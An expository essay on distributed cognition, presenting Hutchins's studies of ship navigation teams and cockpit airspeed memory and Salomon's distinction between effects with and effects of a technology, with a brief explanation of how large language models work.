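# Distributed cognition and thinking with AI: the accounts of Hutchins and Salomon applied to generative AI

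## What does it mean to say that thinking is distributed?

Distributed cognition is the view that people often think together with other people and with tools, and that explaining this thinking requires studying the whole arrangement as well as the individual mind. Edwin Hutchins, an American cognitive anthropologist, developed this view from the 1980s onward by watching navigators on Navy ships and pilots in airline cockpits. Gavriel Salomon, an educational psychologist at the University of Haifa, and his colleagues asked what computers do for their users' minds. Later writers have combined the two bodies of work and applied them to generative AI systems, mostly large language models, which produce new text, code or images in response to requests.

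Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but most people who went to school can find it with a pencil, using long multiplication. They write one number under the other, lining up the units, and start at the right, where 2 times 3 is 6, so they write 6 under the line. Two more single-digit products complete the first row, 686. The next row is 686 again, shifted one place to the left because the middle digit of 822 stands for twenty. The last row is 2,744, shifted two places because the 8 stands for eight hundred. Adding up the columns gives 281,946.

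A person multiplying 343 by 822 on paper only has to work out nine products of single digits in their head, do some carrying and adding, and know where each digit goes. The paper keeps every intermediate result in view, and the columns keep track of the tens and hundreds, so even someone who has forgotten why the rows shift can get the right answer. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) used this example in *Schemata and Sequential Thought* to explain how people could do mathematics at all if, as they believed, brains work by recognising patterns and not by applying rules of logic. They proposed that people turn a hard abstract problem into a series of easy perceptual ones by learning to see the next step, write it down, and look at the changed page to see the step after that.

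One objection is that some people can do such sums in their heads, so the paper cannot be essential. Rumelhart and his co-authors answered that these people are mostly imagining the written sum, and that they could not imagine it if they had never done it on paper. This is a plausible account of where the skill comes from, but it does not show that paper remains part of the thinking once a person can do without it. Rumelhart and his co-authors called their ideas highly speculative. They also allowed that inventing a notation, as opposed to using one, may take a kind of abstract thought that their account leaves out.

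### The classical picture and two departures from it

A representation is anything that carries information about something else, such as a numeral, a spoken word or a pattern of activity in the brain. In the classical picture of cognition, which dominated cognitive science from the 1950s, thinking is the processing of representations inside one head. Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, sketches what follows if the mind is a logic engine: memory is retrieval from a store of symbols, problem solving is inference, the world is the source of problems, and the body is an input device. The founders of the field knew that culture, context, history and emotion mattered to thinking, but left them out, more or less deliberately, because the problem was hard enough already.

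Hutchins agrees with the classical view that cognition consists of processes such as memory, inference, decision making and learning, and that in these processes representations move about and change form. He disagrees with it on two principles.

One principle concerns the unit of analysis, the set of people and things that a study treats as one cognitive system. Traditionally the unit is the person, bounded by the skin. Hutchins instead borrows a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, that the boundary should be drawn so that nothing the study needs to explain becomes inexplicable. In practice, this usually means drawing it where little information crosses. In the multiplication, information passes between page and person at every step, so a boundary at the skin cuts across the heaviest flow of information and leaves unexplained how someone who cannot multiply three-digit numbers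 in their head got the answer. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) states the rule in terms of function. Elements belong to a cognitive process if they work together in it, wherever they are, and sometimes the traditional boundary around the individual is exactly right.

The other principle concerns which mechanisms may count as cognitive. Classical researchers looked for symbols being manipulated in the head, or later for patterns of activation in networks of simple units. Hutchins also includes events such as one person's remark to another, or the movement of a ruler across a chart. His best short example involves an artefact, a made thing that carries or transforms information in a task. To find the speed in knots of a ship that covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, navigators can convert the units and divide. They can instead use a nomogram, a printed sheet with three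 logarithmic scales, for distance, time and speed. They lay a straight edge through 4,000 on the distance scale and 7 on the time scale, and it crosses the speed scale at about 17. This works because logarithms turn division into subtraction, and the designer has spaced the scales so that a straight line performs the subtraction.

The computation here is a division, but the navigator finds two marks, lines up an edge and reads off a third. Hutchins insists on distinguishing the skills a person needs to handle an artefact from the computation that the handling achieves, and he thinks cognitive scientists went wrong by confusing the two. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* he restates this criticism as a category error, in which researchers mistook the properties of a person interacting with a social and material world for the properties of whatever is inside the person. An observer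 who saw only the question and the answer might well credit the navigator with a mental division that never took place.

The charge is strong, but if the abilities in question arise from the interaction of person and world, someone has to describe how. Hutchins admits in the same paper that he did this very incompletely in his best-known book, where he described the navigators' tools and social organisation but wrote almost nothing about their bodily practice.

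In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013), Hutchins calls distributed cognition a way of looking at all cognition, since even a single brain is a large system of interacting parts. He says that no experiment could prove or disprove this perspective, though specific hypotheses framed within it can fail. The perspective should therefore be judged by whether it helps researchers find things they would otherwise miss. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) raises this issue with the case of a student who keeps well-organised notes on medieval history. One can consider the student alone, the "person-solo", or the student together with the notebook, the "person-plus", and say that the larger system has learned whatever is in the notes. Perkins concedes that this is an odd way of talking and asks whether it is illuminating. He argues that it is, largely by pointing to work such as an engineer's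 design of a bridge, where tables, drawings, software and colleagues hold much of what the job requires, so a psychologist who tested the engineer in an empty room would learn rather little about how bridges are designed.

### Across people, between head and world, and through time

Hutchins and his colleagues distinguish three ways in which a cognitive process may be distributed.

Thinking may be spread across the members of a group. Hutchins gives the example of a queue at a counter. The line records the order in which people arrived, so nobody has to remember the whole sequence. Anyone who can see the line can work out who is next, and it updates itself when a person leaves. Groups can therefore have cognitive properties that their members lack. But in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his book on ship navigation, Hutchins warns that two heads are not always better than one, and he reports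 computer simulations of groups in which more communication did not always help.

A process may also depend on coordination between internal structure, such as a learned skill, and external structure, such as the layout of a page. The multiplication and the nomogram are both examples. The navigator needs both skill and the printed sheet to find a speed, and coordinating the two takes effort of its own.

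Finally, a process may be distributed through time, so that the products of earlier thinking change what later thinking has to do. Navigators know that a ship's speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, so they can tell with almost no calculation that 1,500 yards in three minutes is 15 knots. Someone once had to work out that rule, and everyone since has had a simpler problem. *Practices of distributed intelligence and designs for education* (Pea, 1993) describes tools as carriers of earlier reasoning, which later users exploit with little awareness of the struggle behind it. Descartes's coordinate graph, once a startling invention, is now routine work for schoolchildren. Hollan and his co-authors note, however, that a culture's ready-made solutions can also blind people to other ways of thinking about a problem.

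### Offloading

Offloading means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. Hollan and colleagues treat it as a basic regularity of human behaviour that people do this whenever it is practical. The familiar form is storing information, as with a shopping list, but Pea draws attention to another. A designer can build part of the reasoning into an object so that it limits what the user can do and makes some mistakes impossible. A navigator using the nomogram, for example, may misread a scale but cannot make a mistake in the algebra, because using it requires none.

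Hutchins, following the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, thinks such artefacts let people do a task with different abilities, and that it is not quite correct to say they amplify the mind. A person who writes something down and reads it later has remembered it by writing, reading and knowing where they put the note, without acquiring a stronger memory. This distinction affects how we interpret better results with an artefact, which would be evidence of a more able person if artefacts amplified abilities. If artefacts instead reorganise the task around other abilities, better results are evidence about the person and the artefact together, and the person's own abilities need a separate test.

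One can accept all this without saying that the artefact thinks. Pea prefers the phrase "distributed intelligence" because, in his view, people "do" cognition and the objects they design do not, although he expressly left artificially intelligent software out of the discussion. Dror and Harnad, in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, are firmer. They argue that thinking is a mental state, and that a technology without mental states can contribute to a person's thinking without being a thinker. Defenders of the extended mind go further than either, holding that an external resource can be literally part of a person's mind. Hutchins's method does not depend on settling this dispute, since one can trace how information moves through a system without deciding which parts of it have minds.

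### Where the idea came from, and its two main lines

The term "distributed cognition" dates from the mid-1980s, but the ideas are older. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between the child and other people and then within the child. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a single mind in *The Society of Mind* (1985) as a society of simple agencies, none of them intelligent by itself. Bateson contributed the rule about boundaries and the remark that memory is half in the head and half in the world. The idea that a community can remember came from the anthropology of knowledge. John Roberts proposed in 1964 that one could describe a society's memory by asking what information it has, where the information is and how it can move.

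As Hutchins recounts in *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, he trained as a cognitive anthropologist and spent 1975 and 1976 in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, studying how people reasoned in public litigation. He then went to work for the US Navy. In November 1980, after most of a week among a ship's boilers and pumps, he went up to the navigation bridge, partly for fresh air, and the navigation team caught his attention. When he returned to the topic in 1984, he still meant to study how individuals think in natural settings. He didn't see how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team until after his first period of observation at sea.

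Salomon approached distributed cognition with schools in mind. In 1993 he edited *Distributed Cognitions*, which included the chapters by Pea and Perkins and his own, "No distribution without individuals' cognition". In the extracts in New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, he accepts the central idea. When a physician reaches a diagnosis with the help of colleagues or an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules), the diagnosis is a joint product that cannot be credited to either partner alone. But he complains that theorists reacting against traditional psychology had dismissed the individual altogether, which left the theory "truncated and conceptually unsatisfactory". In his view, the partners bring something to the collaboration and each can also grow through it, so that the next one starts from a higher level. He thought education should aim to develop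 both the ability to offload tasks well and other abilities that people gain through the partnership but that depend on it less.

Hutchins's and Salomon's accounts are separate theories. Michaelian and Sutton (2013), in *Distributed Cognition and Memory Research*, place Salomon's volume among several separate efforts in anthropology, education and design, and credit Hutchins and his colleagues in San Diego with taking the approach furthest. The two men ask different questions, but their views don't flatly contradict each other. Hutchins gave two chapters of his book to how navigators learn, and Salomon built computer tools on the idea he was criticising. Watching a pupil do long multiplication, Hutchins would want to know how the pupil, the pencil and the columns together produce the right answer, and where errors could arise. Salomon would want to know what the pupil gains from doing it.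 *Partners in Cognition* (1991), which he wrote with two colleagues, had already divided that question into effects with a technology and effects of it. The same arrangement can do very well at producing right answers and badly at teaching the pupil, or the reverse.

### What a large language model does

Both questions now apply to a technology that neither Hutchins nor Salomon was considering. A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text by having it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make the correct tokens more probable. Further training on sample answers, human judgements and tasks that a computer can check makes the model respond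 usefully to requests. The user supplies a prompt, which may include documents as well as a question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with an element of chance, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the reply is complete. Many current models generate long stretches of intermediate working first, and some can run a search or a program and have the result added to the text. The prompt, the working, any added results and the reply must all fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, so nothing carries over between conversations unless the surrounding software saves it and adds it to a later prompt. A fluent answer may also be false unless someone adds a step that checks it against a source or a test.

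## How does a cockpit remember, and how does a ship find its position?

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. At low speed it produces too little lift, and below a certain speed it stalls, meaning it abruptly stops holding the aircraft up. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge, which enlarge the wing and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed that leaves a safe margin above the stall. The crew can't extend everything early, because at high speed the air puts too much load on the flaps. They have to make each change close to the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight, and the weight differs from flight to flight.

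In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins asks how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots, keep track of these speeds. He takes the whole cockpit as the unit of analysis and asks what a psychologist would ask about one person's memory, namely what holds the information and how it gets from one place to another. His account is stylised. He based it on an airline's operations manual, recordings of crews in simulators and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit, and left out transcripts because he thought the technical detail would overwhelm readers who don't fly.

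### Setting the speeds

One pilot flies the aircraft while the other, the "pilot not flying", talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew have time to spare, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's gross weight from the fuel panel, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. The pilot then opens a booklet with a card for roughly every 2,000 pounds and picks the one for 122,000. Someone worked out the speeds for each weight long ago, so neither pilot has to calculate anything. The pilot not flying only has to match the weight to a card.

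| Wing setting | Speed on the 122,000-pound card (knots) | Marker on the dial? |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps at 11° | 155 | No |
| Slats out, flaps at 15° | 152 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps at 28° | 142 | No |
| Slats out, flaps at 40° | 137 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 28° | 132 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 40° | 128 | Yes |

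The speeds down to 137 knots are minimum manoeuvring speeds, and the other two are landing speeds. A landing speed must be high enough for the pilots to control the aircraft, and to climb away if they cannot land, but low enough for the aircraft to stop on the runway.

The pilot not flying puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, along the rim of their airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The pilot flying repeats the numbers so that the other pilot can hear any mistake. During the final checklist, both pilots compare their own speed bugs with the other pilot's and with the card, and say aloud that they have done so.

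The same speeds now exist in several forms, which last for different lengths of time. The printed card is durable. Nothing the crew do changes it, and it stays correct for as long as the aircraft is in service. The markers are malleable, but they stay where a pilot puts them, through any interruptions, until the next approach requires new positions. The spoken numbers vanish at once, so the other pilot has to be listening, but speech is useful because pilots' eyes are usually busier than their ears. The pilots presumably remember some of the speeds as well, though Hutchins says that nobody can know how well, or for how long, without further evidence.

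With so many copies, the pilots can easily catch a slip such as a marker at 172 instead of 177. The copies are less help if the pilot picked the wrong card, because then they will all match and all be wrong. To catch that mistake, someone has to check the weight shown on the card against the fuel panel, which takes only a glance because the card normally sits a few inches below the panel.

### Why the markers are not a memory aid

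At about 7,000 feet above the airfield, the crew start slowing the aircraft to speeds that require slats and flaps, and the needle on the dial moves anticlockwise towards the marker at 227. As it gets close, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0". The pilot not flying moves the flap handle to the matching label, the slats extend, and the aircraft can safely slow to 177 knots. The pilot flying calls for the first flaps near the 177 marker and for more near the 152 marker. The markers divide the dial into regions, and the pilots have learned to see each region as belonging to a wing setting, so neither needs to read a number from the scale. They still have to remember which setting goes with which region, because the dial doesn't label them.

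Hutchins argues that the speed bug changes the pilots' task, and that the common description of it as a memory aid is mistaken. He imagines a crew without markers. They would have to remember the speeds, remember which wing setting goes with each one, read the needle's position as a number and compare the numbers. A crew with markers only has to judge by eye whether the needle is near one. Both crews can get the flaps out at the right time, but the markers do not improve the pilots' memory for numbers.

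In Hutchins's view, the cockpit remembers the speeds. The crew and their equipment create a record, keep it, and use it to organise what they do ten to fifteen minutes later. Hutchins thinks any such process should be called memory, wherever it takes place. He calls the pilots' skills, card, markers and dial together a functional system. The term comes from the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria and means a set of structures, some inside people and some outside, that work together to perform one task. Adding the markers replaces one functional system with another that does the same job but demands less of the pilots' memory.

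The markers clearly change the task, and they may also change what the pilots remember. To set the markers, the pilots have to read, say and hear the speeds, and Hutchins himself suggests that this may help them remember the numbers. He did not compare what pilots could recall with and without the markers. Some philosophers also object to calling a cockpit a cognitive system, but his description of how the speeds travel through it would hold even if they were right.

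### A marker that became a ruler

The airspeed dial has another marker inside it, an orange one that pilots call the salmon bug. It shows the target speed they have selected. On the final approach, the pilot not flying must speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots off that target. The base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. Pilots have learned to check the needle against the marker instead of reading the speed and subtracting.

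The designers did not plan for pilots to use the base of the marker as a measuring tool. The engineer who wrote the specification for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification did not set the width of the base. The engineering drawings show the base just fitting between the large marks on the scale, which are ten knots apart. The engineers wanted to keep the scale readable, and a base of this width never hides more than one large mark.

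If the speed strays, the pilot not flying says something like "five knots fast". The pilot flying can then act on the difference without looking away from the runway or doing any arithmetic.

### From a landmark to a pencil line

One person can usually do all the navigating on the open sea, but when a large ship enters or leaves port, the work can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. *Cognition in the Wild* describes such a team aboard a US Navy helicopter transport, which Hutchins gives the pseudonym *Palau*. Keller and Bazerman (1996), reviewing the book in *Review Symposium*, describe how the team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position in San Diego harbour, usually every three minutes.

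Two bearing-takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. Each has a telescopic sight with a compass scale aligned by the ship's gyrocompass, so the scale shows the true direction of whatever is in the sight. At a signal over the intercom, they take the bearings of three landmarks the team has already chosen. Suppose one is a lighthouse to the southeast. Navigators count degrees clockwise from north, so the bearing-taker reads 135 and reports it over the intercom. The recorder, on the bridge, writes it in a log and repeats it aloud to the plotter.

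The plotter sets a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, to 135 degrees and lays it on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed lighthouse and the base lines up with the chart's directions. The lighthouse is southeast of the ship, so the ship must be northwest of the lighthouse, somewhere along the arm, and the plotter draws a pencil line there. By this point the direction of the lighthouse has been represented as the angle of a telescope, a number on a scale, a spoken number, a written entry, a setting on a protractor and a line. Hutchins calls each of these a representational state, and he treats moving from one to the next as the computation that finds the ship's position.

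Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the team draws three. Hutchins explains in his later paper on people and things that the three lines almost never meet at a single point and instead form a small triangle. A large triangle means there was an error somewhere between sighting the landmarks and plotting the lines on the chart. He adds that the navigator's anxiety tends to grow with the triangle. Another team member measures the depth of the water, and the team occasionally compares its visual fixes with radar.

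Before the next round, the plotter must judge where the ship will be in three minutes and choose landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles. If two lines are nearly parallel, a small error in one bearing moves the crossing point a long way. Hutchins describes, from his videos, several ways navigators try out a possible line before drawing it. They may look at the chart and imagine the line, move a finger through the air about half a metre above the paper, trace the line on the chart with a fingertip, or lay down the arm of the hoey and shift it about. None of these leaves a lasting mark, so an analysis of only the written and spoken numbers would miss them.

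### Errors, and the loss of the gyrocompass

Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the teams they watched made a surprisingly large number of mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who saw only the finished chart would not have suspected how many there had been. The third line accounts for part of this success, and the order in which sailors learn the jobs accounts for another part. They start with the simplest job, taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting as they gain experience. The people who receive the information have therefore usually done the jobs that produced it, so they have a good idea of how it might go wrong.

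The same division of labour also lets mistakes through. A bearing-taker can read a bearing off a scale as three digits without thinking of it as a direction, and so may report a number that is nowhere near the landmark's direction. The plotter, who has to turn the digits back into a direction, is more likely to notice. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving bearing-takers a display of the full circle of directions so they can spot implausible numbers. They also point out that people under stress from heavy work make more mistakes and have less attention left for noticing other people's.

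An engineering breakdown once disabled the gyrocompass as the ship was coming into harbour. Without it, the bearing-takers could report only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To turn this into a true bearing, the team had to add the ship's magnetic compass heading and two corrections. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. For example, if the compass heading is 40 degrees, the deviation is 2, the variation is 13 and a lighthouse is 80 degrees to the right of the bow, the lighthouse's true bearing is 40 + 2 + 13 + 80 = 135 degrees.

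This is easy to do once, but the team had to do it for three landmarks every few minutes while the ship moved through the harbour. The number of additions depends on how they organise the sum. If they add all four numbers for every landmark, a fix takes nine additions. The heading and the two corrections are the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship does not turn, so someone can add those first, get 55, and then add each landmark's angle to it, which takes five additions in total. One person might do all the adding, or two people might each do part.

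The team at first tried different calculation methods and ways of sharing the work, rather chaotically, then settled into a stable routine of the kind one would hope a designer would produce. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that nobody designed the most important part of the routine. People adjusted to what their neighbours gave them or asked of them, and these adjustments produced a new division of labour. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

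The evidence does support a more modest version of that claim: a group can arrive at an efficient routine that none of its members had in mind. But it comes from a single incident, so it doesn't show how often teams in this position settle on a good routine, or whether an officer who stopped to assign the additions would have found one sooner. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes how Hutchins later returned to his videos to examine another possible explanation, that the way navigators use their bodies helps a team adapt when something goes wrong.

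### One speed problem, different skills

The team also needs to know how fast the ship is going. Suppose it has covered 1,500 yards in 3 minutes. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so the ship is going 30,000 yards per hour. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so the speed is about 15 knots.

Experienced navigators skip this arithmetic by using the three-minute rule. Hutchins (2010) explains in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* that the rule works because a hundred yards is about a twentieth of a nautical mile and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so the twentieths cancel out. The navigator spreads a pair of dividers between two positions on the chart that are three minutes apart and moves them to the printed scale of yards. With one point on zero, the other falls on 1,500. The navigator ignores the last two zeros and reads 15 knots.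 The answer is slightly too high because a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, but the error is little more than one per cent.

The dividers look the same whether the navigator is reading a distance or a speed. Hutchins emphasizes this because it means the result depends on the navigator knowing how to look at the scale, as well as on the scale itself.

The three-minute rule gives no immediate answer if the ship has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. By arithmetic, 4,000 yards is 2 nautical miles, and 2 × 60 ÷ 7 is about 17.1 knots. The nomogram, the printed sheet with three scales described earlier, gives the same answer with a straight edge. In general, with distance in yards and time in minutes,

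speed = 0.03 × distance ÷ time,

and taking logarithms turns this into

log(time) + log(speed) = log(distance) + log(0.03).

Suppose the three scales stand upright at equal intervals, with distance in the middle. A straight line crosses the middle scale halfway between the heights at which it crosses the outer two. If those heights are the logarithms of the time and the speed, the middle height is half their sum. The designer therefore prints the distances on a logarithmic scale of half the size and shifts it by a fixed amount to account for the 0.03. Every straight line across the sheet then joins a matching time, distance and speed, and the user can read them off without knowing why the method works.

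Every method the navigator can use relies on the same relation between distance, time and speed, but each requires different skills. Working on paper requires division, using dividers requires a steady hand, and using a nomogram requires reading scales accurately. *Cognition, Distributed* distinguishes the computation from the skills used to perform it. Because different skills can produce the same answer, watching someone get it right does not reveal which skills they used.

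Someone can also use the instrument skilfully and still compute the wrong thing. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice on a ship due west of its harbour at noon who was asked how much farther west they could go and still be back by four o'clock. He measured the distance the ship could cover in an hour and stepped it off four times from the harbour entrance. He used the instrument correctly, but forgot that the ship was already some way out and had to come back. If the ship was one hour from harbour, it could go west for another hour and a half and then take two and a half hours to return. A more experienced sailor saw the mistake from the marks on the chart.

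Hutchins takes the distinction further by comparing Navy navigation with the traditional navigation of Micronesia, in the western Pacific. Micronesian navigators use no charts. They judge their progress by how islands near their route move against the stars, and where there is no suitable island they imagine one. He argues that a single description of the problem and its constraints covers both traditions, although they represent the problem very differently and use different means to solve it.

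### The case against "amplification"

Hutchins objects to the word "amplify" for all the navigators' tools. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who contributed to the same *Review Symposium*, quotes Hutchins's most direct statement of the objection: "None of the component cognitive abilities has been amplified by the use" of the tools. Hutchins thinks people do better because each tool gives them a problem that suits their abilities. They are good at recognising patterns and handling objects, and less good at long division.

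The argument against amplification is most convincing when the tool clearly replaces one activity with another, as the nomogram does. It is weaker for a tool like the bearing-taker's telescope, which lets a person see farther using the same ability as before. Whether a given artefact amplifies an ability or replaces it can partly be tested. If the nomogram amplified skill at arithmetic, the people who were best at arithmetic should also be best with the nomogram. If it replaces arithmetic with scale reading, someone who is poor at arithmetic but reads scales carefully might do better than they do. Hutchins did not run this comparison, and based his argument on an analysis of what each method requires.

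### Cognitive ethnography

Ethnographers study a group of people by spending time with them and recording what they do. Earlier anthropologists who used this method to study thinking focused mostly on what people knew, and often tried to find out by asking what words meant. Hollan and colleagues call their version cognitive ethnography, and use it to study events and how people use what they know. Researchers may interview people, take part in the work themselves, or make audio and video recordings and study them in detail.

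They also have to learn the work. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts before he studied the *Palau*. He also qualified as a commercial pilot and completed a training course for the Boeing 747-400. Without such knowledge, an observer might not realise that a glance at a dial was a check, or that silence on the intercom meant something had gone wrong.

The method's great advantage is that much of what it studies is in plain view. A psychologist who wants to know how one person remembers a number has to infer what happens in that person's head. In a cockpit, Hutchins could see the card, the markers and the needle, and hear the pilots say the numbers, so he could follow a speed through most of the process without making any claim about the pilots' brains. Observers also find practices that nobody would think to ask about. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots routinely switch their weather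 radar to its test pattern to remind themselves that a final transfer of fuel is in progress. The researchers say that only observation could have revealed this use, which appears in no specification for a weather radar.

Observation is much worse at showing what causes what. Crews almost always set their markers, so an observer has few chances to see what happens when they don't, and a crew that left them out would probably differ in other ways too. Hollan and colleagues admit this limit. Some ship navigators, for example, say that they feel a bearing as a direction from their own body, so that to someone facing northeast, 135 degrees is to the right. This feeling may help them notice wrong bearings, but the researchers say that observation alone cannot settle this, while an experiment with expert navigators could. They recommend using fieldwork to find questions and experiments to answer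 those it leaves open. Hutchins's studies of ships and cockpits contain a lot of fieldwork and few controlled comparisons.

The researcher also has to decide where the system ends. Latour complains that Hutchins sometimes treats the harbour as if it were just there for the navigators to look at. The same body of engineers and cartographers that made the charts also put up some of the landmarks, so part of the work of matching the world to the chart was done long before the ship arrived. Latour also expects the objection that applying routine knowledge must be very different from producing new knowledge. He believes that historians of science have found much the same distribution of thinking in laboratories, and he criticises Hutchins for making so little use of their work. Studies of the ship and the cockpit cannot settle whether the two kinds of work differ, since people in both settings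 follow procedures that others have spent years refining.

### What the studies meant for computer design

In 2000, Hollan and colleagues proposed distributed cognition as a foundation for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them. They thought the field had concentrated too much on one person at one machine. They wanted designers to begin by watching how people already did a job, because a new display could easily destroy something useful that nobody had noticed.

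Their main example is the airspeed tape, a strip of numbers on a screen that replaced the round dial in many cockpits. The tape shows the current speed accurately, but Hutchins explains in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that the dial gave pilots more information. Its needle points to a different place at high and low speeds, so pilots can tell roughly how fast they are going from the corner of their eye, and the whole range of safe speeds is always in view. The tape looks much the same at any speed and usually hides the limits of that range. Many pilots told Hutchins they were uncomfortable with the tape but found it hard to say why. At least one fatal accident has been linked to a crew losing track of their speed while using a tape.

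Boeing later offered a digital copy of the old round dial. Hollan and colleagues thought this was probably an improvement, but wondered why the designers had needed to copy the whole instrument. Someone who understood which features of the dial mattered could have built them into the tape, and Hutchins's group designed such a tape. It always shows the range of safe speeds, with the current speed moving up and down within it.

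Some computer displays did help. Pilots often have to descend to a given altitude by the time they reach a given point. In older aircraft, they work out the rate of descent by arithmetic. If the point is 30 miles away and the aircraft covers 6 miles a minute, they have five minutes, so to lose 10,000 feet they must descend at 2,000 feet a minute. Newer Boeing cockpits have a moving map with a green arc that shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude at its present rate of descent. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls just short of the point. Hutchins notes that the computer has no information about which point the altitude applies to, and that the pilot never works out the rate, so neither does the whole computation. He recommends that designers use automation to show pilots their options in a form that is easy to see, and that they generally not use it to make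 decisions for pilots.

He also wants designers to consider how information reaches the second pilot. To reduce how often its aircraft flew at the wrong altitude, one airline told the pilot who set a new altitude to announce it and keep pointing at the display until the other pilot had read it aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the number of opportunities to notice a mistake from four to eight. That is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the count doesn't measure how often pilots noticed one.

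Outside the cockpit, Hollan and colleagues drew on how people use traces of earlier activity. A worn patch on a door handle shows where to take hold of it, and the papers someone used last are on top of the pile. Computer files usually lose such traces, so Hollan and others changed some text editors to show in the scroll bar which parts of a document people had been reading or editing, and for how long. Hollan and colleagues recognised that this raised privacy problems, and thought that users should own these records and decide who could see them. They also studied how people arrange things to save themselves thought. Cooks, for example, tell identical spoons apart by leaving them beside key ingredients or on the lids of their pans. They point out that computer users can do something similar by leaving a file near the trash icon as a reminder to delete it.

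Hutchins's group had not yet, by its own account, carried out the full cycle of fieldwork, experiment and design on any single problem. Hutchins came closest with a new autopilot control panel, which he based on a study of how pilots thought about the autopilot's modes. According to *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, his group installed a prototype in a NASA simulator and compared it with the Boeing 747-400's panel.

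## What is the difference between effects with a technology and effects of it?

*Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon and colleagues, distinguishes effects with a technology from effects of it. Effects with a technology are changes in what people achieve while using it, and effects of a technology are changes in what they can do later without it, as a result of having used it. For example, a simulator trial of a new control panel can show how well pilots fly with it, but researchers would also have to test the pilots without the panel to find out whether they had learned anything from using it.

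One effect can be large while the other is close to zero. Pea describes a forest ranger who measures trees every year to estimate how much timber a plot contains. She needs the diameter of each trunk but can only measure around it, so she has to remember that the circumference is about 22/7 times the diameter, set up the equation and solve it. For a trunk 6 feet around, the answer is 6 × 7 ÷ 22, or about 1.9 feet. Then she gets a tape with a stretched scale, on which the mark for 1 foot is about 3.14 feet from the end. She wraps it around the trunk and reads off 1.9. Like a navigator using a nomogram, she no longer has to solve an equation and risk making a mistake.

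The tape makes her faster and more accurate, which is an effect with the technology. Years of using the tape may teach her nothing about circles, and if she loses it she will have to go back to the equation, which she may have forgotten.

The two effects also require different comparisons. A pupil's essays might score 50 out of 100 with a plain word processor and 70 with a program that gives advice, so the effect with the program is 20 points. After a term of using it, the pupil writes an essay without it and scores 58. That is 8 points better than before, but pupils improve over a term anyway. If similar pupils who never used the program went from 50 to 55, the effect of the program is 3 points. If they went from 50 to 60, it is minus 2, and the pupil would have done better with ordinary lessons. The effect with the program is 20 points in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the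 program helped the pupil learn.

### What makes a tool a partner

Salomon and colleagues were mainly interested in computer programs that do some of the mental processing in a task. They called working with such a program an intellectual partnership. In the New Learning Online extracts from his 1993 chapter, Salomon explains that distributed thinking has no single location, much as a family may spread its savings over several investments. It also involves sharing, he says, whether of tasks, authority, language or experience. This description doesn't require the program to understand the task.

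The partnership may leave the person with a cognitive residue, which is a skill, strategy or habit that lasts after they stop using the program. Salomon and colleagues were looking for residues that transfer to other tasks. A pupil using a word processor might learn which menu contains the spelling checker, which is no help on paper, but might also get into the habit of asking whether each paragraph has a point, which is useful in any writing.

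Pea had made a similar distinction in 1985. He separated "pedagogic" systems, which aim to make their users self-sufficient, from "pragmatic" ones, which let children do things they might not manage alone. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. Pea proposed a variation that would compare the answers of a child working with a computer to those of a child working alone, on tasks typical of a particular stage of development.

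Salomon and colleagues argue that effects with a technology and effects of it both depend on mindful engagement, which means working with the program deliberately and with some effort. The reason is fairly clear for effects of a technology, since someone who accepts a program's corrections without considering them has mostly practised accepting corrections.

It is less obvious that effects with a technology require effort. The best support for this comes from programs that give users many choices. Perkins, one of Salomon's co-authors, uses the name "fingertip effect" for the belief that people automatically take advantage of whatever is within reach, and he thinks the evidence is against it. Researchers who studied pupils with word processors found that they mostly fixed spelling and grammar, made small changes of style and printed neat copies. They hardly ever used the program to reorganise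 what they had written. Experienced writers did use it to reorganise their work, but they had already been doing that by hand.

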